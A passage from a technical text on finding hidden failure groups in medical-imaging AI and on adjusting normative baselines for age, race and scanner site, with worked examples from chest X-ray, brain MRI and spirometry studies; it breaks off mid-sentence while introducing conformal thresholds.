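An expert can also review the model's errors and look for a pattern. A radiologist found the drain shortcut this way, after seeing that many of the cases the classifier missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set to measure the effect. The method needs no list of categories, but it depends on what the reviewer notices, and a rare group may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern. It also relies on the archive's labels being correct. If a worn joint is labelled normal in the archive and the model also classifies it as normal, the prediction counts as correct and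 the reviewer never sees the X-ray.

The remaining audit uses clustering, in which software sorts images into groups with similar features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used features from the classifier's last layers to divide each label's test images into two to five clusters, then compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one. It failed for the limb X-rays, where implants appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other, and worn joints in 12% and 8%. Even when clustering succeeds, somebody has to look at the images and work out what they share.

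### Letting software propose the groups

More recent methods develop the clustering approach. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines what they look for, an "error slice", as a group for which

average loss in the group > average loss overall + ε

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and ε is the smallest gap that matters. The members must also resemble one another. Without that condition, a list of all the model's mistakes would qualify, and it would explain nothing. The search needs images that the model did not train on, because a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly and leaves few errors to group.

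In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version of the DOMINO method. They described each image using features from CLIP, an outside model trained on ordinary pictures and text, along with the predictions of the classifier under audit. Software learned 15 groups from one set of images and then sorted another set into them, without needing the correct diagnoses.

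To check the method against a known answer, the researchers added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest X-rays. Both marks were more common on training images that showed an enlarged heart. The researchers treated the lines as recorded and the tag as hidden. Comparing X-rays with and without lines missed most of the difference in accuracy, while comparing the discovered groups gave figures close to the true ones.

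Bissoto and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 22,281 unaltered test X-rays from an archive with more than 80 recorded factors. The classifier's task was again to detect an enlarged heart.

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Share of enlarged hearts found | 10–98% | 39–60% |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |

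Most of the discovered groups' apparent advantage comes from the worst one, which had an accuracy of 0.61. The classifier had flagged about 98% of its members, whether or not their hearts were enlarged. In effect, the group consists of images that the classifier calls abnormal, and the method could assemble it because the classifier's predictions were among its inputs. The accuracy of such a group is the share of alarms that are correct, which is useful to know but does not identify a kind of patient. Without this group, the lowest accuracy among the discovered groups is 0.76, not far below the 0.80 among the recorded groups.

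The same explanation probably applies to a group of skin lesions that Bissoto and colleagues found in the 2025 study, where the classifier was right only 5% of the time. The group held 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant.

Other discovered groups are harder to dismiss. In one, mostly men with a high body mass index, the classifier found only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The predictions may have shaped this group too, since a group of low-scoring images will contain many missed cases.

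Bissoto and colleagues then tried to explain the groups using the recorded factors. The angle of the X-ray mattered most, and patients' age, sex and race mattered much less. Pacemakers stood out in a group with an accuracy of 0.76, although only 200 test images had labels for them. For seven of the 15 groups, at least part of the description was "unknown". In two groups where most patients had tubes or other devices, the classifier found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, and no recorded factor explained the gap. The 39% figure has a margin of error of 18 percentage points, so the true gap could be small.

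### Differences the model has learned to ignore

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) states a more basic objection to clustering a model's own features. Training encourages a network to discard variation that seems irrelevant to its task. If that variation causes the failures, clustering can't find it because the features no longer contain it.

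The imaginary model that sees only drains would give an untreated collapsed lung and a healthy lung the same features, so clustering those features could not separate them. This may also be why clustering worked for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on drains, which their classifier had learned to detect, but not on worn joints, many of which it had learned to treat as normal. Using features from an outside model such as CLIP reduces the risk, but that model misses some differences too.

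Halimi and colleagues, who work at the medical AI company AZmed, avoid learned features altogether. They use a Fourier transform to split each image into coarse and fine patterns, then record the average strength at each level of detail:

P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all points (u, v) at distance r from the centre

F is the Fourier transform. Small values of r correspond to broad shapes, and large values to fine detail. Images with similarly shaped profiles go into the same cluster. The profile reflects properties such as sharpness, noise and image processing, which hospitals seldom record.

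They trained classifiers on the CheXpert archive and tested them on three others. For fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays, the worst group they found had an AUROC of 0.645. When they divided the same images by age, sex or angle, no group fell below 0.82. AUROC also varied more between their clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of sick and healthy people. The variation was sometimes nearly twice as large, so chance does not explain the result.

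The 0.645 is less useful than it looks, because it matches the result for a group of leftovers, formed by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images. Those images have little in common except being unusual. In nine comparisons on the three outside archives, performance on the leftovers was worse than average seven times and better twice. On CheXpert itself, it did not stand out. The method therefore seems best at finding images that differ technically from the training archive. It would probably miss a small local feature such as a drain, because the profile does not record where in the image a pattern lies.

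Written records are another way around the objection. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, combined image features with radiologists' reports and recorded details such as the angle of the X-ray. They deliberately trained classifiers with one of three faults: a shortcut based on medical devices, a shortage of sick patients seen from the side, or wrong labels on 30% of the sick patients seen from the front. The table gives the share of the ten most typical images in the best discovered group that belonged to the failing group. The last row gives the share among all misclassified images, without any grouping.

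| Information used | Shortcut | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and recorded details | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Recorded details only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Reports and recorded details | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The 0.91 figure overstates performance because the recorded details included the angle that defined the failing group. Wrong labels were the hardest fault to find, and they are the fault most like illness filed as normal. Only three of the seven combinations that Liu and colleagues tried did better than no grouping. When they used recorded details alone, more than half the runs produced no usable group.

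An auditor would probably also get lower figures than these. The researchers allowed up to five groups per run and reported the one that best matched the known answer, which an auditor would not have. They also kept only classifiers with an accuracy gap of at least ten percentage points. The method does give useful hints about causes, because it picks out words that are more common in the reports of misclassified patients. For the device shortcut, these included "tube" and "line".

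*Beyond Metadata* instead estimates the missing details from the images. A clinic chooses characteristics such as age band, camera or image quality, and obtains a predictor for each. The clinic corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with known values, then audits the model by predicted group. Known values for 2–5% of the images were enough to achieve most of the improvement.

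The predicted groups matched the true groups on the characteristic most closely tied to failure for 83% of eye photographs and 82% of skin images, compared with 38% and 29% for simple clustering of the images. On chest X-rays, agreement was 71%, compared with 72% for simple clustering and 84% for ExMap, a method that clusters maps of the image areas a model relies on. When the researchers used the predicted groups to retrain models, accuracy in the worst-served group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, but for the strongest method on chest X-rays it fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

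The main attraction of this method is that a doctor can act more easily on a group called "poor image quality" than on one called "cluster 6". Its weakness, which it shares with fuller labelling, is that it would have found the chest drains only if somebody had put them on the list.

### Searching for hidden groups with an anomaly detector

Nearly all of these studies audited classifiers. A builder can adapt the search to an anomaly detector by starting with healthy people, whose false alarms are the easiest errors to count:

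1. Radiologists check a sample of X-rays filed as normal against the written specification. Otherwise a cluster of overlooked disease could pass for a cluster of false alarms.
2. The builder describes the confirmed X-rays with features from an outside model and leaves out the anomaly score, so that the groups do not simply collect high scores.
3. Software clusters half of the patients' X-rays, and the builder notes which clusters have the highest false-alarm rates.
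4. The builder sorts the other half into the same clusters and measures the rates again.
5. A radiologist looks at X-rays from a suspect cluster, mixed with others, and tries to name what they share. If there is a candidate, someone labels it on new X-rays and compares the false-alarm rates with and without it.

The second half matters because the worst cluster in the first half may look bad only by chance. If a detector flags 5% of healthy people in every group, the worst of 15 clusters of 100 people will typically show a rate of about 9%. Suppose one cluster has 15 false alarms among 100 people in the first half and 12 among 95 in the second. If its true rate were 5%, the second half would show a rate that high well under 1% of the time, so the cluster's higher rate is probably real.

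To check for missed illness, the builder repeats the search with sick people whose diagnosis does not depend on the archive's labels, looking for clusters where the detector flags few of them. This group should include patients who have not yet been treated, because drains and other devices may otherwise raise the score rather than the illness itself. Removing a shortcut is a separate task, and a repair that works at one hospital may fail at another.

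If the radiologist can't name what the X-rays in a suspect cluster have in common, the builder can still report the detector's error rate on them and show examples. Until someone finds the cause, the clinic can have radiologists read similar X-rays without the detector's score.

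## Adjusting the baseline for age, sex, race and site

When an audit traces false alarms to a recorded attribute such as age, the model's builder can let the baseline vary with that attribute. Brain norms already vary with age and sex.

### Predicting what is normal for one person

A deviation score normally divides the gap between a measurement and its prediction by the standard deviation of such gaps in healthy people. Rutherford and colleagues also allow for the model's own uncertainty:

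z = (y − ŷ) / √(σ² + σ*²)

Here y is the measured thickness of the cortex in one brain region, ŷ is the predicted thickness, and σ² is the variance among healthy people. The added variance, σ*², measures the uncertainty in the prediction itself.

In an invented archive of healthy people aged 20 to 80, thickness averages 2.90 − 0.008 × age, in millimetres, with a standard deviation of 0.10 at every age. Over the whole archive, the average is 2.50 and the standard deviation is 0.17, which is larger because it includes the differences between young and old. The detector flags scores above 2 or below −2.

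| | Aged 75, measures 2.14 mm | Aged 25, measures 2.45 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without age | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Score without age | −2.1, flagged | −0.3, passed |
| Predicted with age | 2.30 | 2.70 |
| Score with age | −1.6, passed | −2.5, flagged |

Adding age removes a false alarm for the older person and reveals an unusually thin cortex in the younger one.

The table leaves out σ*², which matters when the archive holds few people of a given age. If the model's prediction for 25-year-olds were uncertain by 0.10 mm, the younger person's score would shrink from −2.5 to −1.8 and the detector would not flag them. This reduces false alarms among people of rarely recorded ages, but it also hides illness among them. σ*² accounts only for attributes included in the model, so if race is left out, the uncertainty does not increase for Black people, however few of them are in the archive.

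### Brain norms with and without race

Rutherford and colleagues began with a published set of norms for 148 brain regions, trained on about 58,000 people and adjusted for age, sex and site. Nobody knows their racial make-up, because many of the original studies either did not record race or did not share it. The researchers applied the norms to two studies that had recorded race, UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project (average age about 29).

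White people's scores centred on zero across the brain. Asian and Black people's scores were negative in most regions, so the norms made their cortex look thinner than normal. In the Connectome data, scores differed significantly between White and Black people in 55% of regions.

The researchers suspected that the 58,000 were mostly White. To see whether such an archive could produce this pattern, they trained new norms on archives they knew were mostly White, once with age and sex and once with race added. They kept most of the Black and Asian participants for testing. The table gives the share of regions where average scores differed significantly.

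| Comparison | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black, Connectome | 51% | 5% |
| White and Asian, Connectome | 49% | 9% |
| White and Black, UK Biobank | 37% | 7% |
| White and Asian, UK Biobank | 25% | 19% |

The race term clearly brought the groups' averages closer together. But in the Connectome data, adding it raised the share of regions where raw prediction errors, y − ŷ, differed between White and Black people from 28% to 54%. This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 51% to 5% for deviation scores, because a deviation score is essentially the same error on a different scale. The model calculates its scores after transforming the measurements to fit a bell curve, which may explain part of the mismatch.

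Rutherford and colleagues then tried to predict each person's race from their scores in all 148 regions together. If the race term had removed every difference between the groups, this should have been impossible. But in the Connectome data, the mean AUROC rose from 0.81 without the race term to 0.85 with it. In UK Biobank, it rose from 0.73 to 0.77.

### What a race term can and cannot fix

The race term adds one constant per group to the prediction for each region. This can shift a group's average, but the model still uses the same age effect and the same spread of scores for every group. Suppose a group has the right average but varies 30% more widely than the rest of the archive. A detector that flags scores beyond ±2 would flag about 12% of the group's healthy members instead of 5%, and no constant could correct that. The constants also do not change the relationships between regions,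 which a predictor given all 148 scores can use.

The racial groups are also crude. "Asian" mostly refers to people with South Asian backgrounds in UK Biobank, and probably to people with East Asian backgrounds in the Connectome data. Rutherford and colleagues stress that race stands in for a mixture of ancestry, racism, income and environment, so the differences they found have no direct biological meaning. Some of these differences may come from the software, which aligned every brain to a template built from 129 White people, 15 Asian people and one person of mixed race.

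Very small training groups cause a separate problem. The Connectome training set included 710 people, about 14 of whom were Asian. An average from 14 people is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the model sets a group's expected thickness too high by that much, the share of its healthy members who score below −2 rises from 2.3% to about 4%.

Such errors could also explain why race became easier to predict. Everyone in a group receives the same wrong constants, so the pattern of errors across 148 regions can reveal which group a person belongs to.

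| Group | People in training, roughly | AUROC without race | AUROC with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, Connectome | 14 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Black, Connectome | 36 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Asian, UK Biobank | 59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Black, UK Biobank | 59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With race in the model, the smallest training group was by far the easiest to recognise, and it accounts for the whole rise in the Connectome mean. Four groups are too few to prove the explanation. A builder could test it by redrawing the 14 people several times and checking whether the pattern of scores changes each time. Either way, a high AUROC here is a sign that the correction is incomplete, but it does not measure any group's false-alarm rate.

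In UK Biobank, including the race term changed Asian people's average scores from negative to positive in some regions and the reverse in others. It also made their scores slightly more extreme. Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to either the small training group or the rigid form of the term. They expect more flexible models to help, but not to make up for people missing from the training data.

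Whitbread and colleagues offer one such model, a network that learns the whole distribution of a measurement at each age instead of an average and a spread. They tested it partly on simulated data in which people over 65 split into two groups whose measurements drift apart. A value halfway between the two peaks is then rare but close to the average, so an ordinary deviation score would miss its rarity. But the simulated archive held 47,000 people, and the two groups were the same size. A second peak made up of only 14 people would be much harder for a network to find, and finding it would not show whether those people were healthy.

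### Two sets of norms for the same lungs

Doctors have argued for much longer about race in lung-function tests, where the norms affect jobs, pensions and operations. In one such test, spirometry, a patient takes a full breath and blows it out as hard as possible. The main results are the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV₁) and the total volume exhaled (FVC). A laboratory compares each result with the value predicted for a healthy non-smoker, and usually treats it as abnormal if it falls in the range of the lowest 5% of the reference population.

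For decades, many laboratories lowered predicted lung function by about 12% for Black patients and about 6% for Asian patients. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research network, replaced these fixed reductions with separate equations for different groups. It based them on measurements from 74,187 people in 33 countries, including 57,395 White, 8,255 South East Asian, 4,992 North East Asian and 3,545 African American people. In 2022 it published a single equation called GLI Global. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that this equation uses the same people and statistical method, but leaves race out of the prediction and gives more weight to people from the smaller groups.

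*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime et al., 2023), an official statement of the American Thoracic Society, shows how much the choice can matter. Its example is a 40-year-old man, six feet tall, with an FEV₁ of 3.50 litres.

| Equation from 2012 | Predicted | Lower limit | The man's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3.84 litres | 2.95 litres | 91% of predicted, normal |
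| White | 4.50 litres | 3.56 litres | 78% of predicted, abnormal |

GLI Global generally predicts a value between the two. The society now recommends this equation for everyone, and 30 of the 33 participants in its workshop supported that position. Of the three who disagreed, one thought patients should be compared with people of the same self-identified race, and another worried about losing precision. The third accepted dropping the separate equations but objected that GLI Global still uses race in its weights. Bhakta and colleagues concede that it does and call the equation a composite of races.

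### How many people change category

The choice of norm matters most for people near a threshold. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied three norms to data from a US health survey. Among Black people, 36.9% had an impaired FEV₁ by the norm for White people, 21.3% by a mixed norm and 9.3% by the norm for Black people.

A complete switch from the 2012 equations to GLI Global would have these effects in the United States, according to projections from survey data:

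| Decision | People whose category would change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether breathing is impaired | 12.5 million | One common type of finding would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 2.28 million | About 750,000 Black adults could lose it and 1.27 million White adults could gain it |
| Disability payments to veterans | 413,000 | About $1.1 billion more a year for Black veterans and $0.5 billion less for White veterans |

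The firefighting figure includes many people who would never apply for the job. The Department of Veterans Affairs has also questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

The choice of equation can also affect whether surgeons recommend an operation. In an experiment, 225 US surgeons each read one version of a lung cancer case in which only the equation differed. The African American equation put the patient's expected FEV₁ after the operation at 49% of normal, and 79% of the surgeons who saw that figure recommended removing the affected lobe. GLI Global put it at 42%, and 53% recommended the operation. Yet *Association of preoperative lung function with complications* (2024) reports that the choice of equation makes no meaningful difference to how strongly lung function is associated with lung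 complications after such operations. The change in equation therefore altered the surgeons' recommendations while giving them little information about the patient's risk.

### The argument over adjusting for race

The main argument against separate equations is that they can include the effects of deprivation in the baseline. People in the reference population don't smoke and have no known lung disease, but many grew up with polluted air, second-hand smoke or repeated chest infections, all of which can stunt lung growth. Bhakta and colleagues cite estimates that social disadvantage lowers FEV₁ by about 0.4 litres in children and young adults. If such exposures are more common in one group, that group's equation counts the resulting loss as normal.

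The main argument for separate equations is that some of the difference between groups may be harmless, in which case a common norm mislabels healthy people. Wallbanks (2026) points out in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic* that people whose ancestors lived near the equator tend to have longer limbs and a shorter trunk, so they may have smaller lungs than other people of the same height.

The main question is therefore how much of the gap is harmless, and the evidence on it is poor. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which social and economic factors explained from 2% to 43% of the difference in FEV₁ between Black and White people. In one study, sitting height explained up to 40% of the remaining variation, but other studies found that body proportions explained much less.

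The 40-year-old man's two lower limits are 0.61 litres apart, and his result is 0.55 litres above the lower one. If the White equation describes healthy lungs and the gap is partly harm and partly harmless difference, his result is abnormal only if harm accounts for at least 90% of the gap. The review's highest estimate is 43%, less than half of that. But income and education are crude measures of what someone breathed as a child, so the true share could be well above 43%.

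Evidence about later health does not settle the matter either. Black and White people with the same percentage of predicted lung function have more similar death rates under a single equation than under separate ones. Supporters of a single equation often cite this, but Bhakta and colleagues warn that it may be a coincidence, since lung disease is not a major cause of the difference in death rates. In the data behind the US projections, both sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. At the usual threshold, GLI Global flagged more of the Black people who later became ill, but also more of those who did not. It flagged fewer White people in both groups.

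Wallbanks is most worried about the reverse, because White patients' results can rise by up to 15% of the predicted value, which could make early lung disease look normal. The normal range is also wider because the equation pools groups that differ, as in the two-group example at the start. He adds that GLI Global included no new people. The 2012 project left out large samples from Oman, Iran and Pakistan because they varied too much, and those samples are still missing.

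Cooper and Stanojevic agree in *Author Reply* (2026) that lung researchers have done a poor job of including diverse populations. They answer that race-neutral results match symptoms, scans and death rates more closely in several studies, and that every existing equation, with or without race, relies on an outdated idea of health. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues surveyed 66 US lung specialists for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (2026). Of these, 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. Only 29% of those invited replied, and nearly all respondents worked at academic hospitals.

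Since the norms are about equally accurate overall, the better choice depends on what happens to the people flagged. A common norm is safer where an abnormal result leads to a scan or a second test, because an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than years of untreated lung disease. The case for a common norm is much weaker where a single cut-off decides whether someone may work. Bhakta and colleagues recommend that employers and insurers stop using strict cut-offs unless they offer another assessment, such as an exercise test.

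Both sides see value in comparing patients with their own earlier measurements. Bhakta and colleagues discuss measuring everyone's lungs between the ages of 20 and 25, when they are near their largest, and Wallbanks calls a similar plan the only reliable way to know what is normal for one person. This would detect later losses in patients of any race, but as with any personal baseline, earlier damage would be counted as normal.

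Dropping race from an equation doesn't mean that a laboratory should stop recording it. Wallbanks fears that laboratories will stop, and that researchers will then be unable to study unequal care. As a compromise, Hughes (2024) suggests in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* that the report note the patient's ethnic origin but leave the number uncorrected. This helps a model builder because it preserves the information an audit needs.

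A norm can omit race as an input and still be based on one racial group. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* points out that the current equations for total lung capacity and gas transfer (how well oxygen passes into the blood) were developed for White populations. Applying them to everyone is race-neutral only in that the calculation doesn't use the patient's race.

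### Moving a norm to a new scanner

Adjusting for site is easier to justify, because a scanner's effect on the measurements isn't part of a patient's health. A hospital that adopts an existing brain norm first scans some local healthy people. It uses their results to estimate, for each brain region, how far its scanner shifts the measurements and how much it changes their spread. The estimates of age and sex effects still come from the large original archive.

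Alyas and colleagues tested how much the choice of healthy local people used to adjust the norm matters. For 15 people under 40 with epilepsy, they adjusted the norm twice, once with 35 healthy people under 40 and once with 35 who were older. They then compared the patients with the healthy group in each region. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.84 and differed by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. When they mismatched sex instead of age, the correlation was 0.94 and the average difference was 0.12. They conclude that the method tolerates a mismatch, which is fair for large abnormalities. But if a subtle disease shifts a region by only 0.2 standard deviations, an error of 0.19 is about as large as the effect.

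The method also assumes that a scanner shifts everyone's measurements by the same amount. If the scanner blurs the thinner cortex of older people more than the cortex of younger people, a correction based on local volunteers aged 25 will be wrong for patients aged 75. Alyas and colleagues advise checking whether the scores of local healthy people still vary with age or sex after the adjustment.

They also varied the number of local people. With 10, fewer than 30% of their estimates of one epilepsy effect fell within the range reported by a much larger study. With 30, half did. They note that 30 people give a 98% chance of estimating the local standard deviation to within 30%. Even within that margin, an estimate 30% too low will make a detector that should flag 5% of healthy people flag 16%. If the estimate is 30% too high, the detector will flag about 1% and miss more disease. A hospital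 with few volunteers can repeat the adjustment on random subsets of them and see how much the patients' scores change.

### When site and population coincide

Researchers who pool scans from many hospitals often *harmonise* them, which means removing the differences between sites before training. ComBat, a widely used method that came from genetics, estimates a shift and a change in spread for each site:

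adjusted value = predicted value + (measured value − predicted value − site shift) / site spread

The predicted value depends on recorded attributes such as age and sex, so the method preserves differences that those attributes explain. It treats any other average difference between hospitals as an effect of the scanner.

Harmonisation goes wrong when the hospitals serve different populations. In an invented example, the cortex of people at hospital A averages 2.50 mm, and the scanner there measures it correctly. Hospital B serves a district where untreated high blood pressure has thinned the cortex to an average of 2.42 mm, but its scanner adds 0.05 mm, so the measured average is 2.47 mm. If nobody recorded blood pressure, harmonisation treats the whole 0.03 mm gap as scanner error and adds 0.03 mm to every measurement from hospital B, when it should subtract 0.05 mm. The two hospitals'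 averages then match, and the baseline treats the thinner cortex as normal for hospital B.

The measured gap is the sum of a scanner effect and a population effect, and more scans of the same kind would not separate them. Adding a term for race, income or blood pressure helps only if both hospitals scanned people from each group. If every Black patient in an archive came from one hospital, the model could not separate the effect of that hospital's scanner from the effect of race. Nobody can check how far scanner and race overlapped in the archive of 58,000, because so many of the original studies lack data on race.

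Scanning the same volunteers on both machines, as in the test for the memory clinic, would separate the two effects. If repeated measurements of one person vary by about 0.03 mm, scanning ten volunteers at both hospitals would measure the difference between the scanners to within about 0.03 mm, enough to show that hospital B's machine reads too high. If one of the scanners has been scrapped, the builder can still adjust hospital B's scans to their own average, but doctors need to know that the resulting scores compare patients only with other people at hospital B.

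## Reweighting the data and setting thresholds

Adjusting for age, sex, race or site changes what a model predicts for each person. A builder can also keep the same attributes and change how much each record counts in training, what training penalises, or how high a score must be to raise an alarm.

### Counting each record by its chance of entry

In the lung-scar example, 40% of the healthy people in a hospital's archive had a harmless scar, compared with 10% of the population, because doctors scanned people with the scar more often. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by weighting each record by one divided by its chance of entering the archive.

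| Healthy people | In the archive | Chance of entry | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the scar | 30 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 100 |
| Without the scar | 45 | 0.05 | 20 | 900 |

The scar's weighted share is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, as in the population. Each scanned person represents similar people whom nobody scanned. During training, the builder multiplies each record's error by its weight. Weighting doesn't change the results of a detector that measures only the distance to the nearest stored example, because twenty copies of a record are at the same distance as one.

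Weighting also reduces precision, since a few heavily weighted records dominate the result. A common measure of the remaining precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each record. Here it is about 55, so the 75 weighted records give about as much precision as 55 unweighted ones.

Reweighting cannot recover information about a group of people who were never referred. If doctors had never scanned a healthy person with the scar, the chance of such a person entering the archive would be zero. The weight, which is one divided by that chance, would be undefined, and there would be no record to apply it to. Likewise, reweighting UK Biobank's other volunteers cannot show what the brains of people with pacemakers look like.

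The weights must also include every feature that affected entry to the archive. In the version of the example with an unusual rib, doctors scanned 30% of people who had the scar, the rib or both. Weights based on both features restore the population's figures and remove the false link between the two. Weights based on the scar alone would correct the scar's share, but 40% of people without the scar would still seem to have the rib, instead of the true 10%. *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology* reports a similar problem in a real brain-imaging study, where more bias remained when researchers left relevant predictors of participation out of the weights.

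### Reweighting UK Biobank

*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* describes how researchers compared UK Biobank's participants with a representative health survey on 14 characteristics to estimate how likely each participant was to join. The weights based on these estimates ranged from 0.02 to 50.01, so one person at the top counts as much as about 2,500 people at the bottom.

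Such large weights are a problem for a baseline because its limits depend on a few extreme records. In a sample of 1,000 people where everyone else has a weight of 1, someone with a weight of 50 makes up 4.8% of the total. If that person has the lowest measurement, it alone sets the lower 2.5% limit. Builders often cap the largest weights for this reason, but capping restores some of the original skew.

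*Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* describes a similar exercise that found bias in nearly all the associations it examined between demographic variables. Weighting reversed the direction of some. The weighted results may still be wrong, because volunteers can differ from other people of the same age, education and habits in ways that nobody measured.

A builder can test the weights by choosing two characteristics known to be unrelated in the population and checking whether weighting removes any link between them in the archive. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* describes such a link in UK Biobank, where genes outside the sex chromosomes appear to predict a person's sex, although no known biological mechanism could cause this. The link is absent from studies that enrol people more passively, so it probably comes from differences in which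 men and women volunteer.

A brain-scan baseline built from UK Biobank has to correct for each participant's chance of having a scan as well as their chance of joining. The builder multiplies the two chances and weights each participant by one divided by the result. These weights make the sample resemble the whole population, including sick people, which suits a baseline of what is common. For a disease-free baseline, the builder must instead remove sick people and weight the rest to match the healthy population.

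### Giving groups equal shares

*Rebalancing* is a simpler correction. The builder samples records so that each group makes up a chosen share of the training set, often an equal one. This doesn't require estimating anyone's chance of being in the archive, but the resulting training set may not resemble any real population.

In the earlier example of one measurement in two healthy groups, giving the groups equal shares of the data would move the limits to 82.9 and 125.1, and the detector would flag 5% of healthy people in each group. But if an illness lowered everyone's value by 20, the detector would find 61% of the ill people in group A and only 30% in group B. Copying group B's few records to reach an equal share would also add no variety, because fifty copies of 14 people's records still describe only 14 people.

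Balanced training data does not guarantee equal accuracy in brain imaging either. Many brain baselines depend on segmentation, in which software outlines a structure to measure its volume. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which software trained on equal numbers of men and women still outlined three brain regions less accurately in White women than in White men. It also cites a prostate study in which racially balanced training gave the best results for both Black and White patients.

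In their own experiment, they instead trained each method on a single group (Black women, Black men, White women or White men) to outline the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. A traditional method that combines expert-labelled scans, called atlases, and one of the neural networks were both more accurate on people of the same race as those in their training scans. Another neural network, nnU-Net, worked about equally well whether or not the race matched, so the choice of software can matter as much as the mix of scans.

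Reweighting a baseline can't correct volumes that the software measures wrongly. In the experiment, experts' outlines showed differences in volume between Black and White people, but these differences disappeared with all but one of the methods trained on a single group.

### Penalising scores that depend on the group

Another option is to change what the training rewards. FairOD, which Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, built on an autoencoder, adds two penalties to the usual rebuilding error:

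loss = α · (rebuilding error) + (1 − α) · |correlation between score and group| + γ · (change in ranking within groups)

The builder chooses α and γ to set the balance between the terms. The correlation term discourages scores that are higher in one group. On its own, this term could produce useless results, because a detector that flagged people at random would flag both groups equally. The last term therefore favors rankings within each group that match an ordinary autoencoder's, particularly near the top. FairOD requires people's group labels during training but not when scoring a new record.

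Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones covering incomes, credit, tweets and online advertisements. It brought the groups' flag rates close together, and its AUROC stayed near that of the ordinary autoencoder. When they removed the ranking term, flag rates were still similar on most datasets, but the ranking within groups got worse.

FairOD has two weaknesses that matter for a medical baseline. First, its ranking term relies on the ordinary detector already ranking each group well. In the two-group example, the AUROC within group B was only 0.61 for an illness that lowers the value, and the term would reward FairOD for preserving that poor ranking. Second, removing the correlation matches the groups' average scores but not necessarily their extremes, so a group whose healthy scores vary more could still receive more false alarms.

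In *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, Zhang and Davidson (2020) train two networks against each other. The first turns each record into a list of numbers and learns to place normal records close to a fixed central point. A record's distance from that point is its anomaly score. The second network predicts the person's group from the list, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Zhang and Davidson report that this removed much of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy. The method is risky in medicine because a group and a disease can share a feature. A thin cortex is typical of both old age and dementia, so a network that learns to remove information about age may also remove some signs of dementia.

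### When disease rates differ

FairOD is designed to flag groups at equal rates, which is reasonable if the groups are equally likely to be ill. If they are not, even a perfect detector would flag them at different rates. For example, if 100 of 1,000 people in group A are ill and 200 of 1,000 in group B are, a perfect detector would flag 10% of group A and 20% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
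|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a perfect detector | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged if the rates must be equal | 150 | 150 |
| Healthy people flagged as a result | 50 | 0 |
| Ill people missed as a result | 0 | 50 |

With the same total number of alarms, equal flag rates force the detector to flag 50 healthy people in one group and miss 50 ill people in the other. The general reason is that

flag rate = π · (share of ill people flagged) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)

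where π is the share of the group that is ill. If a detector finds 70% of ill people and flags 5% of healthy people in both groups, it will flag 11.5% of group A and 18% of group B. That gap is no sign of unfairness.

Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector does better than chance and flags groups at equal rates, then in at least one group the share of ill people among those flagged must be higher than the group's true disease rate. In the table, two-thirds of the people flagged in group A are ill, although only 10% of the group is. A hospital that used flagged records to train its next model would therefore teach that model the wrong disease rates.

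Equal flag rates may still be the better goal when nobody trusts the recorded disease rates. But when a baseline is trained only on confirmed healthy people, FairOD's penalty compares only healthy people's scores, so it pushes towards equal false-alarm rates, which make sense whatever the disease rates are.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A builder who can't retrain the detector can still change its threshold. *Conformal* methods do this by comparing each new score with those of healthy people whom the builder kept out of training, called the calibration set. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give the standard formula:

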